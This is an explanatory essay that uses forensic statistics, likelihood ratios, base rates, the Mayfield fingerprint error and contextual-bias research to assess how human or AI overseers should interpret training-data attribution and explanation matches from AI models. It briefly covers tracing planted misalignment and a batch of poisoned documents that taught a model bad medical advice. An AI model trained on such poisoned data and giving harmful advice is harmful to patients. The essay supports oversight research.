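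There is also some evidence that planted behaviours are easier to trace than ordinary ones. The Alignment Forum post *data filtering works a lot worse than you would expect* describes attempts to remove ordinary behaviours from a language model by filtering its training data with probes, AI judges and gradient-based methods, including EK-FAC. For most behaviours, no method beat removing documents at random. One target was the phrase "Your feelings are valid". Fewer than 0.2% of the training documents contained both "valid" and either "feeling" or "concern", yet removing 10% of the documents did not make the model say the phrase any less. When the same methods were tested on data with planted misalignment, an AI judge did best and a probe came second.

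The post's experiments suggest a reason. Most of the assistant-like habits they examined also appeared in models trained on only a narrow part of the data. If many different examples can each teach a habit, a model can still learn it from the others after the cited ones are removed. The cited examples may still have contributed to the original model, so a failed retraining check does not prove that the attribution was wrong. But it does mean that an overseer cannot count on removing a behaviour by deleting the examples an explanation displays.

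## How much a match should change an overseer's belief

An attribution tool might give a training document a similarity score of 0.92 for an answer. That score is good evidence that the document influenced the answer only if documents that had no influence rarely score that high.

The likelihood ratio measures the strength of such evidence. It is the probability of that much similarity if the claim is true, divided by the probability of that much similarity if the claim is false. *Advancing a paradigm shift in evaluation of forensic evidence* (Morrison, 2022) explains that the numerator measures how similar the two items are, and the denominator measures how typical such features are of the relevant population. If half of all documents without influence score 0.92 or more, the ratio for a score in that range cannot exceed 2, even if 0.92 seems high.

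### What one flag is worth

Suppose a company discovers that a batch of documents taught its language model to give bad medical advice. To find the answers that the batch caused, the company uses an explanation tool that flags any answer closely resembling the batch. In tests, the tool flagged 90% of the answers that the batch caused and 1 in 66 of the others. This example takes the 1 in 66 figure from PCAST's calculation for firearms examiners. A flag is therefore about 59 times as likely for an answer that the batch caused as for one that it didn't. This number, 0.9 divided by 1/66, is the flag's likelihood ratio.

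The chance that a flagged answer is a real case also depends on how common real cases are. Bayes' rule combines the two:

posterior odds = likelihood ratio × prior odds

The prior odds are the odds that an answer is a real case before anyone sees the flag, and the posterior odds are the odds afterwards. If 1 answer in 1,000 is a real case, the prior odds are 1 to 999. Multiplying them by 59 gives posterior odds of about 0.06 to 1, or a probability of 5.6%.

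Counting answers gives the same result. Among a million answers, 1,000 are real cases, and the tool flags 900 of them. It also flags 1 in 66 of the 999,000 innocent answers, or about 15,136. Only 900 of the 16,036 flagged answers are real cases. With PCAST's upper confidence limit of 1 in 46, the likelihood ratio falls to 41, and the chance that a flagged answer is a real case falls to about 4%.

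### Misreading a flag

A manager who hears that the tool flags only 1.5% of innocent answers may conclude that a flagged answer is 98.5% likely to be a real case. This confuses the chance of a flag given innocence, which is 1.5%, with the chance of innocence given a flag, which is about 94%. Lawyers call this mistake the prosecutor's fallacy. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Legal Probabilism* (2021) gives the example of a blood match that 5% of unrelated people would share. If the probability that the defendant was the source of the blood was 1% before the match, it is about 17% afterwards, not the 95% a juror might infer.

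*The Prosecutor's Fallacy and Expert Testimony* (2025) warns that experts can make this mistake even when they report a likelihood ratio. In this example, a flag is 59 times more probable if the answer is a real case than if it is innocent. The mistake would be to say that a flagged answer is 59 times more likely to be a real case than an innocent one, when it is about 17 times more likely to be innocent.

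A second mistake is to ignore the base rate, the proportion of real cases among the answers being checked. Suppose the company first tries the tool only on answers that doctors have complained about, and 1 in 10 of these is a real case. If the tool's error rates stay the same, a flagged answer has an 87% chance of being a real case. Staff who learn to trust the tool in this trial would be badly misled when the company extends it to all answers, where real cases are rarer.

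Even a much higher likelihood ratio can't make up for a very low base rate. *Quantifying the strength of firearms comparisons based on error rate studies* (Aggadi, Zeller and Busey, 2024) gives a hypothetical example in which a match between a bullet and a gun has a likelihood ratio of 10,000. If 100,000 guns were equally likely to have fired the bullet before the comparison, the posterior odds that the matching gun fired it would be only about 1 to 10. With only four possible guns, they would be more than 3,000 to 1.

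The flags are useful even though 94% of them are false. A flag raises the probability of a real case from 0.1% to 5.6%, and a reviewer who checks only the 16,036 flagged answers, instead of all one million, will still find 900 of the 1,000 real cases. Dismissing the flags because most are false would also be a mistake, equivalent to what the Stanford Encyclopedia calls the defence attorney's fallacy in court.

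A second tool could make the evidence much stronger. If it had the same error rates and its mistakes were independent of the first tool's, a flag from both would mean a 78% chance of a real case. But if both tools made the same mistakes, the second flag would add nothing. In *People v. Collins*, a California case decided in 1968, the prosecutor had treated related features as if they were independent. He had asked a mathematician to multiply the probabilities of several features of a couple who had committed a robbery, including a man with a beard (1 in 10) and a man with a moustache (1 in 4). The product was 1 in 12 million, and the jury convicted a couple who fitted the description. The state's supreme court reversed the conviction, partly because features such as beards and moustaches often go together.

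### Searching for the closest match

A tool that searches a large collection for the nearest item will probably find something close even if the true source is missing. Vanderplas, Carriquiry and Hofmann (2024), in *Hidden multiple comparisons increase forensic error rates*, show how this happens when examiners check whether a tool cut a wire. The examiner makes a test cut with the blade, then slides the wire along it to look for the best fit. For a 2-millimetre wire and a two-sided, 15-millimetre blade, this involves at least 15 separate comparisons. If each has an independent chance e of a false match, the chance of at least one false match in n comparisons is

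1 − (1 − e)ⁿ

Vanderplas and colleagues found no error rates for wire cuts, so they used a rate of 2% from studies of marks left by guns. At that rate, 15 comparisons would produce at least one false match 26% of the time.

Searching a database involves many more comparisons. The size of the FBI's fingerprint database helped implicate Brandon Mayfield, because a large enough collection is likely to contain an unusually close non-match. *Forensic Comparison and Matching of Fingerprints* points out that a larger database is also more likely to contain the true match.

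Training sets can be larger still. Suppose an overseer has no particular documents in mind, so the tool compares an answer with all 5 million examples in a training set. If each unrelated example has a one-in-a-million chance of matching, the search will produce about five coincidental matches on average. If the comparisons are independent, more than 99% of such searches will produce at least one coincidental match. To keep the chance of any coincidental match below 10%, the chance for each example would have to be about 1 in 47 million.

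If exactly one training example was the true source, and the tool had a 90% chance of matching it, any particular match would have only about a 15% chance of being the source. Similar training examples tend to match or fail to match together, so coincidental matches may come in clusters. Clustering makes a search less likely to find any coincidental matches, but the average number is still the error rate times the number of comparisons. *A Fast-Fourier-Transform-Based Dynamic Likelihood Ratio Framework for Controlling False Positives* uses the same calculation for searches of DNA databases.

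Some searches are easy to overlook. ProtoPNet displays only a handful of matches, but to find them it compares 49 regions of a picture with 2,000 prototypes, a total of 98,000 comparisons. Vanderplas and colleagues want forensic examiners to report how many items they searched, how many the search returned and how many they examined closely. A developer could report the same numbers for an AI explanation, or could test the whole search and report how often it finds a match for an innocent output. That rate would apply only to collections of about the same size.

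### Turning a score into a likelihood ratio

The medical-advice tool only flags an answer or leaves it alone. This discards information, because a score just above the threshold is weaker evidence than a very high one. A score-based likelihood ratio uses the score itself. To calculate it, researchers score many pairs known to match and many known not to match, then compare how common the observed score is in each group.

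*A Bayesian machine learning approach for drug target identification* describes a program that uses similarity scores to predict whether two drugs act on the same target in the body. Its developers sorted the scores into 20 bands. For each band, they took the share of same-target pairs that fell in it and divided that by the share of other pairs that did. They then fitted a smooth curve to these ratios.

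The table below applies the same idea to the medical-advice tool, using invented scores and a flagging threshold of 0.7.

| Score | Share of real cases | Share of innocent answers | Likelihood ratio | Chance of a real case, if 1 in 1,000 is real |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Below 0.7 | 10% | 98.5% | 0.1 | 0.01% |
| 0.7 to 0.9 | 50% | 1.4% | 35 | 3.4% |
| Above 0.9 | 40% | 0.1% | 400 | 29% |

The ratio of 59 was an average across flags of very different strength. An overseer with time to check only a few answers should start with those with scores above 0.9.

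The result also depends on which non-matches the researchers use. *Source‐anchored, trace‐anchored, and general match score‐based likelihood ratios for camera device identification* describes three options. In handwriting, researchers can compare the questioned document with samples from other writers, compare the suspect's sample with documents by other writers, or compare documents by any two different writers. For AI, the equivalents would be comparing the answer with unrelated training examples, comparing the cited training example with unrelated answers, or comparing any unrelated answers and training examples. The choice matters if some training examples score highly against almost everything, as happened with influence functions. The third option would then make a match with such an example look like much stronger evidence than it is.

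Score-based ratios can also ignore how rare the shared features are, as *Bayesian Hierarchical Random Effects Models in Forensic Science* notes. Suppose one answer shares a stock apology with a training document and another shares an invented function name. If both pairs score 0.8, they may get the same likelihood ratio, even though the invented name is far stronger evidence.

Getting the size of the ratio wrong can be as harmful as getting its direction wrong. *Defence Against the Modern Arts* (2019), a critique of score-based ratios, points out that a jury may reach a different verdict if it hears "one billion" instead of "one thousand".

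### Checking whether stated strengths deserve belief

A tool is well calibrated if its stated likelihood ratios agree with what happens in tests. For example, a ratio of 100 should come up 100 times as often among real cases as among innocent ones. The log-likelihood-ratio cost, or Cllr, measures how far a tool falls short of giving strong and correct evidence in every case. Van Lierop, Ramos and colleagues (2024), in *An overview of log likelihood ratio cost in forensic science*, give the formula, which amounts to

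Cllr = ½ × [average of log₂(1 + 1/LR) over real cases + average of log₂(1 + LR) over innocent cases]

LR is the likelihood ratio that the tool reports for each case. A perfect tool has a cost of 0, and a tool that always reports a ratio of 1 has a cost of 1. Misleading ratios raise the cost more when they are stronger. Reporting a ratio of 2 for an innocent case adds log₂(3), or about 1.6, to the sum that is averaged over innocent cases, while reporting 100 adds about 6.7.

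The cost of the medical-advice tool depends on which ratios it reports, even if it flags exactly the same answers.

| Ratio reported for a flag | Ratio reported for no flag | Cllr |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1.00 |
| 59 | 0.1 | 0.30 |
| 10,000 | 1/10,000 | 0.77 |
| 1,000,000 | 1/1,000,000 | 1.15 |

A tool that reports a ratio of a million for each flag is worse by this measure than one that provides no information. Here, 0.30 of the score is due to imperfect discrimination, since the tool sometimes confuses real and innocent cases, and anything above that is due to poor calibration. Developers can fix the calibration by correcting the reported ratios, but they need a better tool to improve discrimination.

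How low the log-likelihood-ratio cost must be is less clear. Van Lierop and colleagues reviewed 136 publications on automated systems that produce likelihood ratios, of which 80 reported the cost. The values ranged from 0.0002 to 0.98 for speaker recognition and from 0.12 to 1.66 for face comparison, and much of the variation may come from the test data. The cost also gives equal weight to real and innocent cases. An overseer who expects 1 real case in 1,000 should recalculate it for that base rate, because false flags matter much more when real cases are rare.

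### The dispute over categories and likelihood ratios

Forensic examiners still mostly report categories, such as "identification" or "elimination". Morrison objects that these two categories amount to probabilities of 1 and 0 that two items share a source, which no comparison can justify. Aggadi and colleagues add that an examiner can't reach such a conclusion without assuming something about the prior odds. If a police force rarely submits the right gun, for instance, an examiner should rarely declare an identification, however similar the marks look. Examiners seldom know the prior odds, and learning about the rest of the case could bias them. With a likelihood ratio, the examiner reports the strength of the comparison, and the court combines it with the other evidence. The Royal Statistical Society, the American Statistical Association and the European Network of Forensic Science Institutes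 support this approach.

Categories also make the evidence sound stronger than it is. Aggadi and colleagues calculated that examiners in the firearms study by Monson and colleagues declared an identification for 77% of matching bullets and 0.79% of non-matching ones. An identification therefore had a likelihood ratio of 97 for bullets, and the ratio for cartridge cases was 92. A draft standard for firearms examiners equates "identification" with "extremely strong support", which would mean a ratio above a million on one scale that DNA analysts use.

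*Evidential strength of categorical expert witness statements* (2024) calculates ratios for identifications in several fields, including 376 for fingerprints, 109 for bullets and 17 for handwriting. It also finds that some inconclusive answers are informative. When examiners saw some disagreement between bullets but not enough to eliminate the gun, the ratio was 1/10, almost as strong as the 1/12 for an elimination.

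The main practical objection to likelihood ratios is that jurors find them hard to understand. *Probabilistic reporting and algorithms in forensic science* (Swofford and Champod, 2022) reports that fingerprint examiners worry about this, and about defence lawyers using the uncertainty to create doubt. But jurors misunderstand categorical conclusions too. Aggadi and colleagues cite research in which 71% of laypeople thought a fingerprint "identification" ruled out everyone else.

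The US Army's forensic laboratory stopped using the term "identification" for fingerprints in 2015. *Defence Against the Modern Arts* (2019) reports that the new wording stated that so much correspondence was very unlikely if the prints came from different sources. This gave only the denominator of the likelihood ratio, so in 2017 the laboratory changed the wording to cover the same-source possibility as well. Few other laboratories have followed. Cole and Sola (2025) argue in *First impressions matter* that the reasons include a lack of usable software, resistance from examiners and indifference from courts. Britain's Forensic Science Service, for example, had begun marketing a statistical tool for fingerprints, but the tool disappeared when the service closed.

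Aggadi and colleagues calculated an average ratio for all identifications and also used the spread of examiners' answers to estimate a ratio for each pair of bullets or cartridge cases. They did this because an identification is stronger evidence when nearly all examiners agree on it than when they are split. For bullet pairs that most examiners had declared an identification, the ratios ranged from about 5 to more than 100,000.

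Morrison (2025), in a commentary on their paper, welcomed the use of likelihood ratios but argued that these particular ratios should not be presented in court. They pool the answers of many examiners, and the examiner in a particular case may be much better or worse than average. They may also pool easy and difficult comparisons. In addition, the examiners knew they were being tested.

A pooled error rate can hide large differences between examiners. In the study behind the 1 in 66 figure, 5 of the 218 examiners made 20 of the 22 false matches (*PCAST and the Ames Bullet Cartridge Study*, 2016). Each examiner had 10 non-matching sets, so those five declared false matches in 40% of theirs. Even if they recognised every true match, an identification from one of them would have a ratio of only 2.5. The other 213 examiners together had a false match rate of about 1 in 1,000. Picking out the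 worst examiners after the test somewhat exaggerates the difference between the two groups.

Morrison proposes starting with the pooled results and updating them as an examiner completes blind tests mixed into ordinary casework. The ratio would mostly reflect the average examiner's record at first and the individual's own record later. A statistical model could also adjust for the difficulty of the comparison.

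In *Do evaluative statements in facial identification overstate the strength of the evidence?*, Aggadi, Moreton and Busey (2026) respond that the firearms paper was meant to test whether examiners' words fit the strength of the evidence, not to produce ratios for individual examiners or cases. They call Morrison's solution a step in the right direction. Their new results support their original concern. For one pair of face photographs, more than half of the examiners chose "strong support" for a match. A widely cited scale equates that phrase with a ratio between 1,000 and 10,000, but the examiners' answers implied a ratio of about 27.

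Pooled data are good enough to show that the usual wording is too strong, but Morrison is right that a court needs a ratio that fits the case. An overseer using an AI explanation tool likewise needs a ratio that fits the model and question being examined, because an average over many models and kinds of question could be far too high.

### What an AI explanation would have to report

The tool would have to report how scores are distributed among real and innocent cases, not just a score of 0.92. In the invented example, it could report that 40% of real cases and 0.1% of innocent cases score above 0.9, which gives a likelihood ratio of 400. It would also have to specify the population those percentages come from, including the model version, the kinds of question and the size of the collection searched. The overseer could then supply a base rate for that population.

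The choice of population can greatly change the conclusion. Suppose that, among the million answers, 50,000 are about medicines, including all 1,000 real cases. Innocent answers about medicines resemble the bad documents more than other answers do, so the tool flags 1 in 10 of these innocent answers. Among answers about medicines, a flag has a likelihood ratio of only 9, compared with 59 among all answers. But real cases are also much more common among answers about medicines, at 1 in 50, so a flagged one has a 16% chance of being a real case. A flagged answer about anything else has no chance of being one. An overseer who combined the ratio for all answers, 59, with the base rate for answers about medicines, 1 in 50, would wrongly put the chance at 55%.

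## Contextual bias in examiners and procedures against it

A likelihood ratio from a test applies to a real case only if the examiner judges the case the same way as the test. An examiner who has heard that the suspect confessed may judge it differently. Contextual bias occurs when information irrelevant to a comparison influences the examiner's judgment. A confession may be good evidence of guilt, but it is irrelevant to a fingerprint comparison because it does not change the ridges in the prints.

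The bias can also make a court count the same evidence twice, as Spellman and Quigley-McBride (2023) explain in *Reasoning about Forensic Science Evidence*. Jurors hear about the confession and then about a fingerprint match that the confession helped to produce. Even if they decide the confession was false, it can still influence them through the match.

Examiners can learn irrelevant information in several ways. Police may mention a confession or a criminal record when they submit the evidence. A second examiner who checks a comparison often knows that the first declared a match. The suspect's fingerprint can also cause bias. An examiner who studies that clear print before a blurred mark from the crime scene may see the print's features in the blur. The examiner needs the suspect's print for the comparison, so a laboratory can't withhold it, but it can control when the examiner sees it.

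### The Mayfield error

Spanish police found a fingerprint on a bag of detonators after the Madrid train bombings of March 2004 and sent an image of it to the FBI. An FBI examiner marked seven features in it, such as points where a ridge ended or split in two. He then had a computer search the fingerprints of more than 47 million people for the most similar ones. Brandon Mayfield's was among the candidates, and the examiner declared it a match. Two other FBI examiners and a court-appointed outside expert agreed, but all four were wrong. Spanish police traced the fingerprint to a man named Daoud, and investigators later used his prints to check which features the first examiner had misread.

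According to the Justice Department Inspector General's *Assessment of the Causes of the Fingerprint Misidentification*, the examiner had charted 15 points of agreement between the crime-scene print and Mayfield's finger. Ten of them corresponded to real features of Daoud's finger that happened to lie in nearly the same arrangement as features of Mayfield's; earlier reports of look-alike prints had found at most eight or nine such points. The other five corresponded to nothing on Daoud's finger. The examiner had not marked any of them before the search, and the investigators' experts saw little or no sign of them in the crime-scene print alone.

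The best evidence of bias comes from the seven features the examiner marked before the search, when he had not yet seen Mayfield's print. After seeing it, he reinterpreted five of them to fit it better. For example, he relabeled three apparent ridge splits as ridge endings. Daoud's prints showed that his original interpretation had been right for four of the five.

The FBI examiners also relied on tiny details such as pores and dots. One examiner found a pair of dots very persuasive, but they were missing from another impression of the same finger that Mayfield had given on the same day. The examiners counted the details that agreed and apparently attributed the rest to distortion. European fingerprint experts working with Interpol recommend that examiners who would dismiss a difference in a blurred area also dismiss a similarity there.

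It is less clear whether the second opinions failed because of bias. The second examiner knew that the first had declared a match. The third knew both verdicts and admitted that they had biased him. A panel of outside experts convened by the FBI thought this knowledge had compromised the checks and recommended blind verification, in which the second examiner doesn't know the first one's conclusion. The Office of the Inspector General did not find enough evidence that either the checking procedure or the pressure of a terrorism case had caused the error, partly because the outside expert, who had no FBI colleagues to please, made the same mistake. But that expert also knew the FBI's verdict, so his agreement doesn't rule out that knowing the expected answer influenced the examiners.

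The laboratory did not know that Mayfield was a Muslim when it declared the match, but information about him probably influenced its examiners later. By the time Spanish police questioned the match in April, the examiners knew his religion and that he had represented a convicted terrorist. The third examiner, who headed the unit, conceded that they might have re-examined the match more sceptically if Mayfield had lacked these connections.

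### Giving examiners their own past cases

Dror, Charlton and Péron (2006) used the Mayfield error in an experiment, reported in *Contextual information renders experts vulnerable to making erroneous identifications*. They recruited five fingerprint experts, with an average of 17 years' experience, who agreed to be tested without warning at some point in the following year. Each had declared a match in a real case about five years earlier. A colleague gave each expert the pair of prints from that earlier case, but said it was the pair that the FBI had wrongly matched in the Madrid case. The experts were told to ignore this background and judge only the prints.

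Only one expert declared a match again. Three called the pair a definite non-match, and one said it contained too little information to decide. Two other experts, who had not heard the story, confirmed that all five pairs matched.

Five experts is a very small sample, and the experiment had no control group that re-examined their old cases without the misleading story, so some of the experts might have changed their minds anyway. In the retest by Ulery and colleagues, examiners changed about 11% of their match decisions after seven months. If each of the five experts had the same 11% chance of changing, the probability of four or more changes would be about 1 in 1,500. This estimate is rough because the prints and time intervals differed, but ordinary inconsistency is unlikely to explain the result.

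The result's relevance to normal casework is less clear, because examiners rarely hear that the FBI has already got a pair wrong. Dror and colleagues acknowledge that they chose a strong context, but argue that the result would be serious even if few experts were susceptible. If they had tested 50 experts and only these four had changed their verdicts, that would still be 8%.

Dror and Charlton then tried more ordinary information, such as that the suspect had confessed. According to slides on the National Academies website, six examiners each received eight pairs from their own past cases, half with context and half without.

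| | Decisions | Changed from the original verdict |
|---|---|---|
| With context | 24 | 4 (17%) |
| Without context | 24 | 2 (8%) |

A difference of two decisions could easily be chance. Five of the six changes involved pairs that the examiner had originally rated as difficult. The sixth was an easy pair whose verdict changed from match to non-match, the direction its context suggested. The experiment is therefore stronger evidence that verdicts on hard pairs are unstable than that context changed them. *Meta-Analytically Quantifying the Reliability and Biasability of Forensic Experts* (Dror and Rosenthal, 2008) combines comparisons of experts' judgments with their own earlier ones, and treats instability and the effect of context separately.

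Research has since spread well beyond fingerprints. Glinda Cooper and Vanessa Meterko of the Innocence Project reviewed 29 studies of bias in 14 forensic disciplines. One tested whether the clothes found with a skeleton affect anthropologists' judgment of its sex. Even DNA analysis is susceptible to bias when a sample mixes several people's DNA. *Cognitive Bias Affects Perception and Decision-Making in Simulated Facial Recognition Searches* (Stewart and Kukucka, 2025) cites an experiment in which analysts formed different opinions of the same mixture when they knew one of the suspects had accepted a plea bargain.

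Larger experiments have mostly used lay people. Oberlader and Verschuere (2025), in *Bias is persistent*, asked 308 people, few of whom had experience of such work, to assess the risk that a convicted rapist would reoffend. All completed a standard scale based on his age and criminal record, which indicated a below-average risk. Some also read facts that the scale does not use, such as his lack of empathy for the victim. Of those who read these facts before using the scale, 76% departed from its result, compared with 48% of those who never saw them, and nearly all who departed from it rated the risk higher. The estimated effect was moderate, at 0.40 standard deviations (95% interval 0.14 to 0.68). The study doesn't show how much a confession would influence a trained fingerprint examiner.

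### Can context make examiners more accurate?

Some psychologists think it is too early to remove context from forensic work. The Open University's *CSI* accepts that context can influence examiners but points out that influence is not the same as error. Some studies of this influence had very few participants or no control group, and others did not measure accuracy. An examiner who leans towards a match after hearing about a true confession will be right more often. *The effects of contextual bias on face recognition decisions* supports this, finding that participants were more accurate when the context pointed to the right answer and less accurate when it pointed to the wrong one.

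But higher accuracy can hide a greater risk to innocent people. Imagine 1,000 suspects who have confessed, 800 of whom left the fingerprint. Suppose examiners who don't know about the confessions declare a match for 80% of the true sources and 1% of the others. Examiners who know about the confessions declare a match more readily, so the figures rise to 90% and 5%.

| | True matches declared | False matches declared | Correct verdicts | Likelihood ratio of a match |
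|---|---|---|---|---|
| Without knowing of the confession | 640 | 2 | 83.8% | 80 |
| Knowing of the confession | 720 | 10 | 91.0% | 18 |

In this invented example, examiners who know about the confessions are right more often, but they make five times as many false matches. The extra false matches all involve people who gave false confessions, whom an independent fingerprint comparison would have helped most. A reported "match" is also weaker evidence for the court, although it is worded the same way. *Science, evidence, law, and justice* describes a more detailed model by William Thompson, in which a lower threshold for declaring a match can also markedly increase the risk of convicting an innocent person.

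Thompson (2020), in *Commentary on Curley et al. Assessing cognitive bias in forensic decisions*, argues that people must settle what counts as irrelevant before they can sensibly discuss what to withhold from examiners. A confession is clearly irrelevant to a fingerprint comparison. The surface on which police found the print is harder to classify. An examiner may need to know that it was a crumpled plastic bag, which can distort ridges, but the same description of the scene might also reveal that the bag held detonators.

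### Controlling what the examiner sees, and when

*Cognitive Bias and Blindness*, a survey of 403 experienced examiners in 21 countries, found that most thought they were immune to bias or could reduce it through willpower. Fewer than half supported blind testing. But the experts who reversed their own matches in the Mayfield experiment had been explicitly told to ignore the story. Oberlader and Verschuere cite a meta-analysis of 48 studies in which inadmissible evidence also influenced jurors' verdicts despite instructions to disregard it.

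Linear sequential unmasking controls the order in which an examiner sees information. The examiner first studies the crime-scene print alone and records its features, and only then sees the suspect's print and compares the two. They may revise their first interpretation but must document the change. An expanded version also covers other case information. Examiners should not see irrelevant facts at all, and should see relevant but potentially biasing facts as late as possible.

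The Mayfield case supports the first step, since the examiner's initial interpretation was mostly better than his revised one. With a written record, a reviewer could also have seen that five of the seven features had changed. But changing the order may not prevent bias if examiners still learn the irrelevant facts before their final decision. Oberlader and Verschuere gave a third group these facts only after they had completed the risk scale, and 72% still departed from its result, almost as many as the 76% who had read everything at the start. The data were about 7.5 times more probable if sequencing made no difference than if it helped. When the researchers excluded people who had filled in the scale incorrectly, this ratio fell to 2.75, which is weak evidence. They also tested only the order of information, without the procedure's other safeguards.

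Withholding the facts altogether worked much better in that experiment. Only 48% of the group that never saw them departed from the scale. Laboratories can withhold facts by employing a case manager, who reads the whole file and passes on only what the examiner needs. Spellman and Quigley-McBride point out that this is difficult in a small laboratory, where the person who compares the fingerprints may also have collected them at the scene.

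### Blind verification and line-ups

Blind verification keeps the first examiner's verdict from influencing the second examiner. The FBI fingerprint study suggested that independent checks could catch many false matches. Before the Mayfield case, FBI verifiers always knew the first verdict. Although the unit had made thousands of identifications, its head had not had to settle a disagreement between an examiner and a verifier since 2001. This may mean that the first examiners were very careful or that the checks caught very few errors.

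When a laboratory sends only its matches for verification, the second examiner can guess the first examiner's verdict even if it has been deleted from the file. The laboratory therefore has to include some non-matches and inconclusive pairs. In a small laboratory, the second examiner may also recognise whose work they are checking.

In an evidence line-up, the examiner compares the crime-scene sample with several others, including fillers from people who could not have left it, without knowing which is the suspect's. The National Academies slides describe a 1987 experiment by Larry Miller with 14 hair examiners. When they compared a crime-scene hair with hair from a single suspect, about 30% of their answers were false matches, compared with about 4% when they were given hairs from five people. None of the samples was a true match, so the experiment can't show whether line-ups also make examiners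 miss more true matches.

Fillers also reveal mistakes that would otherwise go unnoticed, because without them a false match looks the same as a correct one. Suppose an examiner wrongly matches one of five equally similar samples in 10% of line-ups. If one sample comes from the suspect and the other four are fillers, the false match will implicate the suspect in only 2% of line-ups. In the other 8%, the examiner will match a filler, and the laboratory will know at once that this is a mistake.

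### Reading an AI match

An overseer usually sees an AI match in the order that sequential unmasking tries to avoid. The model's label comes first, followed by an example that the software chose because it supports the label, often with a similarity score. The example appears beside the input, where it can influence which features of the input the overseer notices.

Stewart and Kukucka's own experiment comes close to this situation. They showed 149 lay people a photograph of a robber and three faces that facial recognition software had supposedly found. None was the robber. The researchers randomly assigned the faces confidence scores of 98, 90 and 84. On average, participants rated the highest-scoring face as more similar to the robber (4.21 on a seven-point scale) than the lowest-scoring one (3.20). But the scores did not affect which face they chose as the robber. Among participants who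 chose a face, about a third picked each one.

Biographical details had a different effect in a second task. Of the participants who picked a face, 51% chose the man said to have convictions for similar crimes, 26% chose the man said to have been in prison at the time of the robbery, and 23% chose the man said to have served in the Coast Guard. Stewart and Kukucka suggest that stories may bias people more than numbers do. They also note that most participants were white, and that the faces were of Black men in this task and white men in the other, so this task may have been harder. It is therefore unclear which result better predicts how seeing the model's label would affect an overseer.

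Professionals can be influenced by the software's ranking as well. Stewart and Kukucka describe a 2012 study in which Dror and colleagues shuffled the results of fingerprint searches before giving them to examiners. The examiners spent more time on whichever print was at the top and declared it a match more often, whether or not it actually matched. A ranked list of training examples could have the same effect on an overseer.

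For an image classifier, sequential unmasking could work like this:

1. The overseer looks at the input alone and records what it seems to show and which parts of it matter.
2. The software displays the reference examples in random order, without labels or scores, and the overseer records what each has in common with the input.
3. The software reveals the scores and the model's label. The overseer may change their mind, but the earlier answers stay on record.

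This order needs adjusting when the question is which training example caused an output. The output is then relevant information, because the overseer can't answer the question without seeing it. The software can still hide the attribution scores and ranking until the end.

Software can also do the case manager's job by removing irrelevant details before anyone sees the match. It costs less than a human case manager and can't accidentally reveal those details in conversation. However, the developer usually decides what it shows. If the software displays only examples that support the model's label, the overseer sees a one-sided selection, like someone reading the FBI's chart of 15 points of agreement. Also showing the strongest matches for the runner-up label would make the selection fairer.

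In blind verification, a second overseer would judge the same input and example without knowing the first overseer's conclusion. In a line-up, developers could mix the cited training picture with fillers, which are similar pictures that the model never trained on and that therefore cannot have contributed to the output. If overseers pick the fillers as often as the cited picture, its resemblance to the input gives them no reason to think that it influenced the model.

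None of these procedures makes an explanation faithful. Even an unbiased overseer would have missed the compression traces that the prototype networks relied on.

### When the overseer is an AI model

An AI model that judges matches may receive the input, the example, the score and another judge's verdict in a single prompt. Instructing it to disregard the irrelevant parts doesn't guarantee that it will. The experiments above all tested people, so they can't show how much irrelevant information would shift an AI judge's verdicts.

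Developers can measure contextual bias in a model far more easily than Dror and colleagues could in examiners. They can give the model the same pairs with no verdict from another judge, with a correct one and with a wrong one. If each test starts a new session, the model has no memory of its earlier answers, so the tests don't need to be five years apart. Developers also need to repeat the same prompt as a control, because a model's answers may vary even when the prompt doesn't. If 8% of verdicts change when the prompt stays the same and 17% change when it includes another judge's opinion, the opinion accounts for only about nine percentage points. With thousands of pairs instead of 48, developers could tell such a difference from chance.

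Withholding context from an AI judge is also easy, because developers can leave the label, score and earlier verdict out of the prompt. Getting an independent second opinion is harder. A second copy of the same model is likely to make many of the same mistakes, even if its prompt omits the first verdict. A different model is a better choice, provided tests on pairs with known answers show that the two models tend to be wrong about different pairs.

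## What people and AI auditors conclude when shown matches

In *HIVE*, Kim, Meister and colleagues (2021) examined what people conclude when an image classifier explains its predictions. They recruited 950 people through Amazon Mechanical Turk and ran 19 studies of 50 people each.

The researchers compared four methods. GradCAM and BagNet produce heatmaps, which colour the regions of a picture that contributed most to the prediction. ProtoPNet and ProtoTree show matches between parts of the picture and stored image patches. ProtoTree arranges its patches in a decision tree and checks at each branch whether the picture contains that branch's patch. The ProtoPNet and ProtoTree studies used photographs of birds because few people can tell similar species apart. They also left out the species names, so participants had to judge the explanations instead of relying on what they already knew.

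### Believing one explanation or choosing among four

In the agreement task, participants saw one prediction with its explanation and rated how confident they were that the prediction was correct. In the distinction task, they saw four predictions for the same picture, each with its own explanation, and had to pick the correct one. The table gives the results for birds.

| Method | Correct predictions believed | Wrong predictions believed | Right prediction picked from four, when the classifier was right |
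|---|---|---|---|
| GradCAM (heatmap) | 72.4% | 67.2% | 71.2% |
| BagNet (heatmap) | 75.6% | 57.6% | 45.6% |
| ProtoPNet (matches) | 73.2% | 53.6% | 54.5% |
| ProtoTree (matches) | 66.0% | 62.8% | 33.8% |

On average, participants found about 60% of the explanations for wrong predictions convincing. With ProtoPNet, they believed 73.2% of correct predictions and 53.6% of wrong ones, so their belief has a likelihood ratio of only about 1.4. If the classifier is right 80% of the time, a prediction that a participant believes has an 85% chance of being right. For ProtoTree, the ratio is 1.05 and the chance is only 81%.

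Kim and colleagues attribute these results to confirmation bias, but some participants may simply have expected a computer to be right. The data can't show how much the explanations contributed, because no group judged the predictions without them. Such a group would have had no basis for judging them, since the species names were hidden.

The distinction task is less vulnerable to this bias because participants cannot believe all four predictions at once. Even participants who tend to accept whatever the computer shows must compare the explanations, much as a hair examiner must compare several samples in an evidence line-up. Across the studies, participants picked the right prediction only about 40% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing.

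The prototype figures of 54.5% and 33.8% come only from pictures that the classifier labelled correctly. Kim and colleagues also tested the heatmap methods on pictures it mislabelled, and the figure for GradCAM fell from 71.2% to 26.4%, barely better than guessing. They did not test prototypes on mislabelled pictures, although an overseer most needs help when the classifier is wrong.

ProtoTree probably scored low because matches are hard to judge. The full tree had overwhelmed people in a pilot study, so participants judged only the last two branches, deciding at each one whether the patch was present in the picture. If both decisions were equally hard, a score of 33.8% means people agreed with the network about 58% of the time at each branch, compared with 50% for random guessing. The tree structure does not seem to have confused them, since they scored 86.5% on questions about a simple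 decision tree.

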